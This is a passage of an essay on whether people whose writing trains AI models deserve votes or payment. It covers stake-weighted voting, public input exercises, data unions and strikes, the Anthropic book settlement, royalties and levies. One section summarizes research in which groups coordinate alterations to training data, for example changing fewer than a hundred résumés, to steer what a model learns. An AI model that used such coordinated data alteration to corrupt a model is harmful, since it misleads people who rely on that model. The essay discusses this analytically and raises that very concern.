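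The view that favors the translator is called the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) explains that many people are drawn to its simplicity: if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a version of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a democracy must settle who its members are before it can decide anything, and he accepted that the answer might be nearly everyone in the world. Such a broad membership seems excessive for a town council, but less so for decisions about AI.

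Being subject to power is narrower. If an employer uses a model to screen applications, a job applicant is subject to rules that she didn't write and can't refuse. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's behavior, ranks the company's instructions above those of businesses that build on the model, and those businesses' instructions above users'. The translator loses her clients, but she isn't subject to anyone's rules in this way.

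In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the best version of the principle that everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it. They find serious difficulties even with this version, and suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected. On that view, the applicant and the translator both have a claim, while the engineer still has very little claim.

### Workers and suppliers

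The engineer's best argument is that he is like an employee. Many people think workers should have a say in how their firm is run, for example through seats on its board, because the firm depends on their work. AI developers similarly depend on contributors' data. If paying wages doesn't give a firm's owners the right to decide everything, it is hard to see why developers who pay contributors nothing should have that right.

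Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people who quit their jobs usually lose a great deal. They therefore call it naive to tell workers, as people often do, that anyone who dislikes how a firm is run can leave. They also think the threat of leaving is a crude way to influence a decision, since it conveys much less than speaking up does. Leaving is even less effective for contributors. An employee who quits at least stops contributing, but if the engineer deletes his answers today, the models already trained on them will stay the same.

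However, companies also depend on suppliers, and they usually pay them without giving them votes. A paper mill has no say over a newspaper's editorials, even though the newspaper couldn't be printed without paper. The engineer seems more like the mill than like an employee, since he never took orders from a developer and can't be fired by one. He can answer that the mill was paid and could have refused to sell, while he was neither paid nor able to refuse. That complaint is fair, but it concerns payment and consent rather than a right to a say. If a courier company uses someone's bicycle without asking, it has to return the bicycle and perhaps pay rent, but it doesn't have to give the owner a vote in how the company is run.

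Workers' claim to a say also depends less on what they contribute than on having to live with managers' decisions. A trainee who started on Monday may have produced nothing yet, but she has a stronger claim to vote on working hours than a retired designer who created the firm's most profitable product. The experts whom developers hire to write training material are in the trainee's position, so they have a good claim to a say in their working conditions. The engineer, like the retired designer, contributed to a product but does not work under the developer's rules.

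Some suppliers get votes. Farmers who own a dairy cooperative, for instance, supply its milk and elect its board. But they have those votes because they founded the cooperative on those terms or joined it later. Contributors could try to negotiate something similar with developers, but their say would then come from that agreement rather than from their past posts.

### One vote per word

If contributing earned votes, people who contributed more should presumably get more votes. Someone who had posted a million words would then get more than 3,000 times as many votes as the programmer got for her 300-word fix. People who argue online all day would outvote people who write one careful page a year. English speakers would outvote speakers of languages with little text on the web, even though the latter suffer most when a model works badly in their language.

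Weighting votes by the value of people's data instead of its length wouldn't solve this. A contributor's Shapley value depends on the test the analyst chooses, so whoever chose the test would also decide how much say each contributor gets. Giving every contributor an equal vote would be better, but then the size of a contribution would no longer matter, and it would be hard to explain why someone who wrote one post should have a vote when her neighbor who wrote none doesn't.

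People can shape a model without having a say over it, though a developer might argue that shaping it already gives them influence. The engineer's answers affected the model but gave him no choice about it. A man who posted abuse for years may have helped a developer train a filter that keeps abuse out, which he probably wouldn't have voted for. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies the theory of voting to AI, distinguishes collective control from merely feeding human input into a model. Control also depends on who takes part at which stage, what they can decide, and how their input changes the outcome.

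### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a different rule: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the choice among the available options would affect her interests, by which they mean how well her life goes and not just her income. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase her stake, and someone with no stake should have no formal power over the decision. Under this rule, equal votes suit a national election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Residents should have most of the say over their town, and each person should decide for herself what to think and where to live.

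Suppose 100 people are voting on whether a model may imitate the styles of living illustrators. Sixty users would each gain 1 unit of well-being, and 40 illustrators would each lose 3. Under simple majority rule, the proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, although it does more harm than good. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, it fails by 120 to 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. In a vote between options *x* and *y*, they give person *i* a weight of

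|*f*(*Iᵢ*(*x*)) − *f*(*Iᵢ*(*y*))|

Here *Iᵢ* measures how well each option serves the person's interests, and *f* is a function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of *f*(*Iᵢ*) always wins. The vote therefore can't produce a cycle in which *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, as simple majority rule can.

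Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is useful even when the stakes are already known, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. Illustrators, for example, clearly have a lot at stake in a rule about imitation, but some might want a ban while others would like to license their style. A vote would show how many were on each side.

This principle gives the translator considerable power over decisions that could put her out of work, and the engineer almost none, despite his expertise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts because, they argue, knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still influence the result by persuading voters, and after the engineer's twenty years of good answers, people might well listen to him.

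Contributing can still matter indirectly, by giving someone a stake. A novelist whose book a model can reproduce word for word has more to lose than most people from a decision about reproducing books. The product designer who hated the thought of a far-right group using a model trained on his work has a less tangible stake, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey count people's interest in running their own lives as a stake too. Neither claim depends on the number of words contributed.

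Stakes are hard to measure, and a developer that estimated them could decide the vote by choosing the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle only as a guideline. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. The translator could use all of hers on automation in her trade, and nobody would have to measure her stake. But if AI threatened her job, her privacy and her children's school, she would have to divide her votes among all three, while the engineer could use just as many on whatever mildly interested him. Angell and Huseby also consider weighting votes separately for each decision, which avoids this problem but requires measuring stakes.

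### When data is about other people

People who consent to contribute data and are paid for it may not be the ones with the most at stake. Suppose a clinic's patients agree to sell their messages to a developer, and an insurer later uses the resulting model to infer from a stranger's emails that he is probably depressed. The stranger contributed no data, so no payment or consent form could have protected him.

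Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that large technology companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, not about the particular people it came from. An earlier draft, *Democratic Data*, criticizes both reformers who want individuals to control their data and those who want individuals to be paid for it. In Viljoen's view, both groups overlook how data puts people into relations with one another. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to govern data. Such institutions could approve uses that do a lot of good, such as medical research that needs many patients' records, where one patient's refusal affects everyone with the disease.

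This is a strong objection to treating payment as the whole answer. It applies best to recorded behavior and personal writing, and less well to the programmer's fix, which reveals nothing about anybody. Even so, a model that has learned to fix software can take work from other programmers. The objection also gives contributors no special standing. The insurer's model affects the stranger more than it does the patients, so a democratic body that represented only the patients would leave out the person who most needs a say.

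It also doesn't follow that a majority should be able to hand over someone's private conversations. She has far more at stake in them than anyone else, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would leave most of the power over them with her. Collective decisions are better suited to what companies may do with patterns they find across millions of people.

### What there is to decide

Disclosure is the issue in which contributors have the clearest stake of their own. A person who doesn't know whether a developer used her work can't object, ask for payment or check that the developer respected her refusal. A panel of contributors could sensibly decide what a public register should contain, but it would also need seats for people who only suspect that a developer used their work.

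Contributors have a stronger claim to a say over some uses of a model than others. An actor whose voice a model can reproduce should have a large say over who may use that voice. If the company that made the model also sells one to the police, the people the police might wrongly arrest have more at stake than anyone who wrote the training data. A model's behavior in ordinary conversation mainly affects its users and the people they use it on.

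The distribution of gains is different because a majority can't vote away what a developer owes to particular people. But if part of the gains belongs to nobody in particular, everyone has a stake in whether it is shared through taxes, lower prices or public shareholdings in AI companies.

### Asking the public

AI companies have so far asked outsiders mostly about model behavior. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Software found two groups with different opinions among them, and the researchers kept only statements with enough support in both, which stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. The researchers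 then merged and reworded the statements so they could train a model on them.

About half the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with those in the rules Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers trained one small model on each set. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, with an especially large difference for disability. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports that the company later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. By 2026 the company had replaced its list of rules with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its credits name five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thank external reviewers.

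OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a similar exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review.

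According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that models may write political material for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. OpenAI did not adopt two other popular proposals, to allow political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for adults. Its worry about tailored messages was reasonable, because participants had judged single answers without considering the effect of campaigns sending millions of them. The people who would receive those messages also have a stake, and hardly any of them were in the sample. But OpenAI didn't check with the participants that its final proposals reflected what they wanted.

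The participants had also written and rated criteria for good answers, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published in *CoVal*. When the researchers used these criteria to score new answers, the higher-scoring answer matched a given person's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People disagree too much for one set of criteria to predict any individual's choices well, so someone still has to decide whose preferences prevail, and in both exercises the company did.

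A survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), concludes that developers have clearly explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. One principle and some revised wording are real changes, but a car company's focus groups can have as much influence. Other proposals would give the public a more permanent role or more independence. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a process for people to keep revising the document that guides a model's training. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

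Anthropic and OpenAI both recruited participants as members of the public, not as data contributors. Anthropic sought a representative sample by age, gender, income and region, then kept only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI. The public is the better choice for setting rules about how a chatbot should behave, since those rules affect people whether or not they contributed any writing. But neither company asked participants what it should disclose about training data or how it should treat people who refuse to contribute. One of Anthropic's participants proposed that AI should take "any and all information" from the latest database, but the moderators removed the statement before the others could vote on it.

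## Can contributors bargain collectively?

Participants in these exercises could advise a company, but they couldn't make it agree to anything. Employees in that position have often formed unions, because an employer that can ignore one worker may have to listen to all of them. An AI developer can ignore one contributor even more easily, because if the programmer asked for a dollar for her post, the developer could train its model without it.

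According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who browse and click don't bargain at all, people who write reviews or label examples have some bargaining power, and platforms have a lot. Known deals fit this pattern. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 deals and found only six that mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Only one of those six has a published value, $2,500, while 15 of the other 67 have published values totaling $677 million.

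### Why one person's data is cheap

A text may take a weekend to write, but copying it costs almost nothing, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of a copy. The programmer also competes with everyone whose data could replace hers.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, worked out how similar data affects prices. Their model is about personal data, so what a seller gives up is privacy rather than work. Suppose a platform wants to predict something about two users, Ann and Beth, such as how much each would pay for insurance. Its uncertainty about each of them, measured as a variance, starts at 1. Each woman's data is an imperfect guide to her own case, and if the platform's uncertainty about her is *u*, buying her data reduces it by

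*u*² ÷ (*u* + 1)

For each unit of uncertainty about a woman that the platform removes, it gains a dollar and she loses a dollar's worth of privacy. If only Ann sells her data, the uncertainty about her falls by half a unit, so she won't accept less than 50 cents.

Suppose that Ann and Beth are very similar, with a correlation of 0.9, and that Beth sells too. Beth's data alone reduces the uncertainty about Ann by 0.9² ÷ 2, or 0.405, which leaves 0.595. Ann's own data then removes only another 0.22, so she will sell it for 22 cents. The same is true of Beth, so the platform pays 44 cents for both women's data, less than it would have paid for Ann's alone.

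Each person loses 63 cents' worth of privacy and gets 22 cents. If they negotiated as one seller, they would count the whole loss and refuse anything below 63 cents each, which is all the platform stands to gain. If they valued their privacy twice as highly, the sale would do more harm than good and a joint seller would refuse it, but the platform could still profit by buying from them separately.

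The low price depends on each woman expecting the other to sell. If Ann expected Beth to refuse, she would refuse 22 cents too, so a promise between them to refuse could hold. But if Beth cares only half as much about her privacy, she will sell for 25 cents whatever Ann does, and Ann will again accept 22 cents. Among millions of people, somebody nearly always cares less. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. They propose an intermediary that would remove what each person's data reveals about others before passing the data on.

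Similar data also weakens the programmer's position, even though she isn't protecting a secret. If she and another person have the same fix, the developer needs to buy it from only one of them and can make them compete on price. If they bargained together, they could ask for anything up to what the fix is worth to the developer.

### A union for information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that contributors negotiate through data intermediaries, organizations that each represent many people. Journalists, researchers and creative workers would form joint ventures across their industries. Social, local and religious communities would do the same for the data they generate. Existing unions and nonprofits could help, and so could government-supported data trusts.

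Members would first have to stop giving their data away. Vincent and colleagues recommend publishing and licensing it in ways that prevent developers from training on it without a deal. The intermediary would then negotiate over money, limits on how a developer may use the resulting models, and reports on how the developer used the data. Members would need an estimate of what their data is worth to judge an offer, and software to store the data securely and track its use.

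The proposal also needs protection from competition law. Competing sellers usually can't agree on a price, because that would make them a cartel. Employees' unions generally have an exemption, but a group of newspapers or freelance illustrators may not. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance or "safe harbor" rules that allow this kind of bargaining. They acknowledge that workers could also form harmful cartels. A broad exemption would also strengthen companies like News Corp, whose journalists get no share of its OpenAI deal, so it would make sense to require that some of the money go to the people who did the work.

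Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives inadequate. One is government regulation, perhaps with a tax on companies that depend on other people's data. They think AI companies have too much political influence for regulation to be enough, that governments would struggle to coordinate, and that regulation alone wouldn't give people a reason to keep producing local information. The other is to rely on open models that anyone can use, but the best closed models may stay ahead, and making money from an open one can still take a lot of capital. The objection about political influence also applies to their own proposal, since companies that can block a tax can lobby against a safe harbor.

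A harder problem is that much of the best material is valuable because it's public. If the programmer's forum hid its answers to put pressure on developers, people with crashing software would lose them too. Vincent and colleagues reply that public information gives the most power to whoever has the capital to exploit it, and that trusted representatives could release it selectively. Selective release may suit a newspaper's archive, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a help forum.

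Jia and colleagues suggest shorter-lived groups. Software would estimate which collections of data would together improve a model at a particular task, and the owners of those collections would form a union to negotiate a single deal. A developer that wanted a model to diagnose obscure crashes might then have to negotiate with the few hundred people who understand them. Those people would have more bargaining power as a group of specialists than as a tiny fraction of everyone who has posted online.

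### What happens when people withhold data

To bargain, a union needs something it can threaten to do, such as strike. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated what would happen if users of a film recommendation service deleted their data. They used a million ratings by 6,040 people and measured how many of each person's highly rated films the software could identify. In some simulations, a random group deleted its ratings but kept using the service, while in others the group left altogether, as in a boycott.

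With everyone's ratings, the software found 77.4% of the films that people liked. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, while a boycott by 30% lowered it to 53.9%. Ranking films by their average rating did only 1.4 percentage points worse than the full system, so the strike's 0.7-point drop removed about half of the benefit of personal data. In a collection with 20 times as many ratings, the strike removed 37% of that benefit.

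Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. For everyone else, a 30% strike removed about 25% of the benefit in the smaller collection but only 4.2% in the larger one. The loss to everyone else is more relevant to language models, because a chatbot doesn't need the programmer's old posts to answer her questions. A strike by forum users would have to work by making the model worse for other people, which gets harder as the amount of data grows.

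Websites' refusals to let AI crawlers in have since allowed a more direct test. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large training collection and removed every page from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on what remained. Average scores across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 42.5% with the blocked pages and 42.8% without them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

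This is partly because other sites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of about 50 words with The New York Times, and after the researchers removed the blocked sites, 0.267% still did. Medical publishers seem to have more leverage. When Fan and colleagues restored blocked medical pages in the later stages of training, the model's factual knowledge improved noticeably.

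These were weak models, however. On one standard multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all three scored about 32%, when guessing would give 25%. Such a test could easily miss what a stronger model would learn from good journalism. But it suggests that news publishers can't assume a developer would notice their absence, even if they all refused together.

### Changing data instead of withholding it

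Contributors can also coordinate what they supply. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of groups that alter their own data so that a model learns what they want it to learn. They define a group's "critical mass" as the smallest share of the population it needs to reach a chosen level of success. They tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times to label people's skills, using almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. Altering fewer than a hundred résumés, a fraction of one percent, was enough for nearly perfect success.

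So a group can have a large effect even if no member has a noticeable effect alone. But the group in this experiment was teaching the model one narrow association that little else in the data contradicted. A strike for better pay would probably have to threaten the model's general quality, which a hundred people couldn't lower this way. Altering data can also mislead people who rely on the model and have no part in the dispute, a moral problem that withholding data doesn't raise.

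*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studied collective action against models whose training protects privacy by limiting the influence of any one record. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues summarize the research in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), and say that this kind of training can make a group less successful. A developer that adopts it to protect its users' privacy could therefore also weaken their bargaining position.

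Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulated two groups, one trying to promote a class of items and the other to demote a different class. Battiloro and colleagues extended the theory to any number of groups and checked its predictions on artificial data and US Census data. They found that a group's success depends on its size and on how well the other groups' aims fit with its own. In negotiations, illustrators who want to ban imitation could similarly weaken those who want to license it.

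### Free riders and old copies

How large a group must be to bargain effectively depends on what could replace its data. A thousand news publishers may be too few, while ten clinics could be enough if they held the only records of a rare disease.

Every member of a group also has a reason to defect. If illustrators refuse to license their work until the price rises, one who quietly sells during the dispute gets paid now and benefits from the higher price later. Data strikes have an advantage because people can often take part without giving up the service. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, suggests dividing workers into segments that strike in shifts, which would spread the burden. That could work for data that people supply continuously, such as ratings or conversations with a chatbot. It wouldn't work for an archive, because a single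 member could effectively end the strike by handing over a copy.

Developers already have copies of much of what contributors might withhold. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists' resistance to generative AI, mentions fan-fiction writers who took their stories off public sites. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that the power of a strike in which contributors withdraw their data depends on how far regulations can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

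Without such rules, contributors can bargain mainly over what they haven't supplied yet. The programmer has no leverage from the fix she posted years ago. But if the next version of the software crashes in a new way, developers may want someone who can work out why.

### Who got a deal?

Publishers have signed many of the known licenses. News accounts for 26 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73. These contracts cover whoever controls the archive. The academic publisher Wiley, for example, was paid for a collection that researchers wrote, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list those researchers among the people who got nothing. News Corp takes part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which may make it harder for the publisher to switch to another developer.

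Smaller publishers often get no offer, and even large ones may have less bargaining power than these sums suggest. Wührl and colleagues note that publishers can't demand much if developers can manage without licenses. They also report that Google let publishers keep their pages out of its AI summaries only if they left its search results too. Reliable estimates of what data is worth would make negotiations easier, but a publisher that depends on Google search would still have to accept Google's terms.

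Copyright societies can bargain for individual creators. A society like ASCAP offers one license for all its members' songs, so a radio station can't pressure songwriters to undercut one another. A similar license for AI training would help people whose work is already registered with a society. It would leave out most forum users, who may own the copyright in their posts but have no society to collect for them.

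Unions can bargain even for people who own no copyright. The journalists at *Le Monde* got their 25% because their union had leverage over the newspaper, not because they could have withheld its archive from OpenAI. In Hollywood, AI was an issue in the 2023 strikes, and both writers and actors approved new four-year contracts in 2026. The actors' contract includes protections against synthetic performers. *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine, reports that 91.42% of returned ballots favored the actors' contract. But *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted, so roughly one in six eligible members voted for it.

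That contract binds studios and streaming services, not every company that might train a model on films, and it does nothing for people who uploaded home videos. Its main value is in the workplace, where AI could replace actors or change what they do. Marciniak (2026) explains in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that higher output per worker can lead to better pay, lower prices, shorter hours or larger profits, and that collective bargaining helps to determine which. Actors had a union and an employer to negotiate with long before AI arrived, but most contributors have neither.

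### Synthetic data and trial and error

A developer that can produce its own training data has less reason to negotiate. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that companies can partly substitute computing power for data by generating synthetic text, but that synthetic text can't fully replace real material on unusual cases and new subjects. Rewriting human work still requires an original, but a developer that has one can generate as many variations as it wants, so a later strike by the author is less of a threat.

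Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can reduce this dependence further. The model attempts a problem many times, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works especially well when a computer can check the result. If a model can keep trying until a program stops crashing, it may not need a fix that someone has posted. The programmer's next discovery could therefore be worth much less to a developer than her last one.

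Somebody still has to choose the problems and, if no automatic test exists, decide what counts as a good answer. This gives some bargaining power to the experts developers hire for that work, but none to the people whose old posts helped the model become good enough to attempt the problems.

A model also can't learn by trial and error what a town council decided last night or how patients responded to a new drug, so people who collect such facts will keep some leverage. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite an estimate that AI models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and much of the rest is in private databases or behind logins. But the company that owns a database usually does the bargaining, not the people whose records are in it.

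### Power without a claim, and claims without power

How much a contributor can demand depends on what a developer still needs from her. That can be very different from what she is owed, which depends on what she did and how the developer treated her.

Wikipedia's volunteers have one of the better claims under the principle of fair play, but they have little to bargain with, since anyone can copy the encyclopedia and they want people to read it. Contributors who have died can't bargain at all. By contrast, an investor who bought a unique medical archive last week could demand a high price for it without having treated a patient or recorded a result. Reddit's power also comes from controlling access. It had made $203 million from data licenses by early 2024, according to Jia and colleagues.

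A union could make the results fairer by giving contributors some of the power that platforms now have. For new work, a price that both sides accept, when either could reasonably walk away, may be as good a measure of what is owed as we can get. But bargaining can also get contributors more than they are owed. A small group might win a large payment by threatening to corrupt a medical model, but this wouldn't show that the developer owed them the money.

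The developer has already taken what it needed from old work, so a low offer for that work mostly reflects that nobody can take it back. If trial-and-error training made forum posts unnecessary, forum users would lose whatever leverage they have left, but a developer that had wronged them by using their posts would still owe them something.

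## How could millions of small claims be paid?

Contributors who can't bargain might still get money through a court, a royalty scheme, a levy or a public fund. Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* describes a debate moving from whether creators are due compensation to how a payment system should work. But it is hard to design the system without knowing what the money is for. If the money makes up for lost income, it should go to the translator whose clients have left. If it pays for useful writing, it should go to the programmer. If it is rent on common property, everyone should get a share.

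| Route | Who pays | Who receives | What sets each share | Claim it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | A developer facing a lawsuit | Members of the class who file claims | The alleged wrong, often at a flat rate | Compensation for that wrong |
| Influence royalty | Each developer | People whose work measurably improved a model | Data valuation | Payment for value added |
| Levy | Companies that sell access to models | Creators, publishers and perhaps libraries or Wikipedia | A formula set by law | A fair return for use |
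| Public fund | Developers, in shares or taxes | Citizens, or people in need | Usually equal division | Common ownership, need or a return on public investment |

### One price for every pirated book

The best-known payment so far came from a lawsuit about piracy. In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, alleging that it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled the following year that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books.

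A book qualified only if it had a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and someone had registered its copyright in the United States in time. The final list had about a fifteenth as many books as the seven million alleged downloads, although many of those downloads were duplicates.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments went out in the week of November 23. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts them at $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the full award. For a traditionally published book, the author and publisher split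 the money equally unless they agree otherwise. Anthropic owes the last $450 million, plus interest, by about December 19, because its stock market listing in November started a 30-day deadline.

The settlement pays $3,000 a book as compensation for piracy, so Faisal's description of that sum as the first court-recognized value for AI training data is misleading. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author anything. The settlement also pays the same for a short picture book as for a thousand-page history, regardless of how much either contributed to a model. This flat rate avoids the problem of valuing data only because the payment isn't for the data's value.

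*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors considered the money small compensation for the threat they face from generative AI. The threat may be real, but this lawsuit could never have compensated them for it.

Even with a flat rate, finding the right people to pay has been slow. In *Anthropic Settlement* (2026), the technology writer Shelley Powers says the administrator still listed seven of her books as disputed in October, though she and her publisher had both confirmed that they agreed on the split. According to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026), an association of textbook authors complained to the judge that the dispute process was confusing and buggy and favored publishers. If claimants can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides.

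The money also goes to whoever owns the rights, who isn't always the author. The games company Wizards of the Coast owns about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books on the list, and it is voluntarily giving its $1.2 million share to the people who wrote them.

These books all had a registered copyright and a named author, which forum posts usually lack. A payment of $3,000 for a book of 100,000 words comes to three cents a word, and at that rate the programmer's post would earn $9. But a settlement like this one would give her nothing, because she published the post openly and nobody had to pirate it.

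### A royalty for each answer

Under a royalty based on measured influence, the developer would try to pay her according to how much her post influenced the model's answers. The developer would record each training text's source and author. Whenever someone used the model, software would estimate which texts had most influenced the answer and credit their authors with a small part of the income. The developer would pay each author once their credits added up to an amount large enough to send.

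Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 400 questions, which is five cents a question, and the developer sets aside a tenth of that for royalties. If the programmer's post gets a fifth of the credit for an answer about the crash, she earns a tenth of a cent. She would have $10 after 10,000 people had asked about it. That many questions may be optimistic for an obscure crash, but $10 is far more than she would get if royalties were divided by word count, and she would get it because her post had helped.

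The calculation has to cost less than the half cent it distributes. Methods for estimating which texts influenced an answer take hours of computing even on small models and often pick out the wrong texts, so running one for every answer could easily use up the royalty. Valuing the training data once per model and dividing a yearly sum would be cheaper, but the programmer's share would then depend on a general test, which probably wouldn't measure the one thing her post is useful for.

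Identifying authors may be harder still. The programmer posted under a username, perhaps from an email address she no longer uses. To pay her, the developer would need her real name, her bank details and some evidence that the account was hers. Someone who wrote about her illness under a pseudonym might rather give up the $10 than reveal her name. If checking each identity cost $2, checking a billion contributors would cost $2 billion, twice the size of a billion-dollar fund.

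California's AB 412, a bill Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, addressed a step that comes before payment, which is finding out whose work was used. It proposed that developers document the copyrighted works they trained on and give copyright owners a way to ask whether theirs were included. Supporters argued that people can't enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers had no complete database of copyrighted works to check, and that large companies could bear the burden but startups couldn't.

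This is a serious objection to making developers work out who owns everything, but a weaker one to letting people search the training data for their own work. If the programmer pastes in a paragraph of her post, software can look for the same words in the stored text without knowing who owns them. Startups would have to keep their data searchable, but that would cost far less than tracing the owners of a billion web pages. A match would show only that the text was in the data, so she would still have to prove that she wrote it. A search for exact words would also miss a rewritten version.

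### A levy on access to models

A levy can be collected without first tracing each use. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, says that licensing deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, and leave out individual creators, small publishers and small developers. It argues that even a perfect licensing market couldn't reach most of the content in a training collection. That seems right, because a developer can negotiate with HarperCollins but not with everyone who has ever written a product review.

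Under Open Future's proposal, a company would owe the levy if it sold access in the European Union to a model trained on publicly available content, no matter where the company was based or where it had trained the model. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. Research would be exempt, and so would releasing a model under an open-source license, unless someone then supplied it commercially. These exemptions fit contributors' weaker claim against the developers of a free model like Olmo 3.

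Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to institutions that look after public knowledge, such as libraries, archives, public broadcasters and projects like Wikipedia. Creators couldn't waive their right to the money, so the programmer couldn't have signed hers away by accepting a forum's terms of service. She would still need a collecting society willing to represent people who write forum posts.

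In exchange, rightsholders would lose the opt-out that European law now gives them for publicly available work. They could still keep developers out with a paywall or another barrier, and could still negotiate over chatbots that look up their pages while answering a question. But someone who wanted people to read her work for free and no company to train on it could no longer refuse the training, though the levy would pay her for it. This would be worse than the present law for the product designer who hated the idea of a far-right group using a model trained on his work. It would also give people who feel as he does a reason to take their work off the open web.

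The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs on its proposal, though the think tank takes sole responsibility for it. Developers might want a levy because it would give them permission to train on the whole public web at a predictable price, and their American competitors would pay the same percentage on what they sold in Europe.

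Governments have used levies like this since home recording made it impossible to license every copy. Germany introduced one in 1965. In 1992, the United States set a royalty of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank media. More recently, the German levy on a consumer's smartphone has been €6.25, whether or not the owner copies any music. France spends a quarter of its levy on cultural activities, much as Open Future would set money aside for libraries and Wikipedia.

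Unlike the proposal, the precedent ties payment to harm. In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled that compensation for private copying must be based on the harm it does to authors. By that standard, a novelist who loses sales to a model could claim something, but the programmer, who lost nothing, could not. A percentage of revenue measures what companies gained, and the arguments from fair play and unjust enrichment support that measure better than the argument from harm does. A developer would also pay even if it made a loss, as its suppliers of electricity and chips would expect it to.

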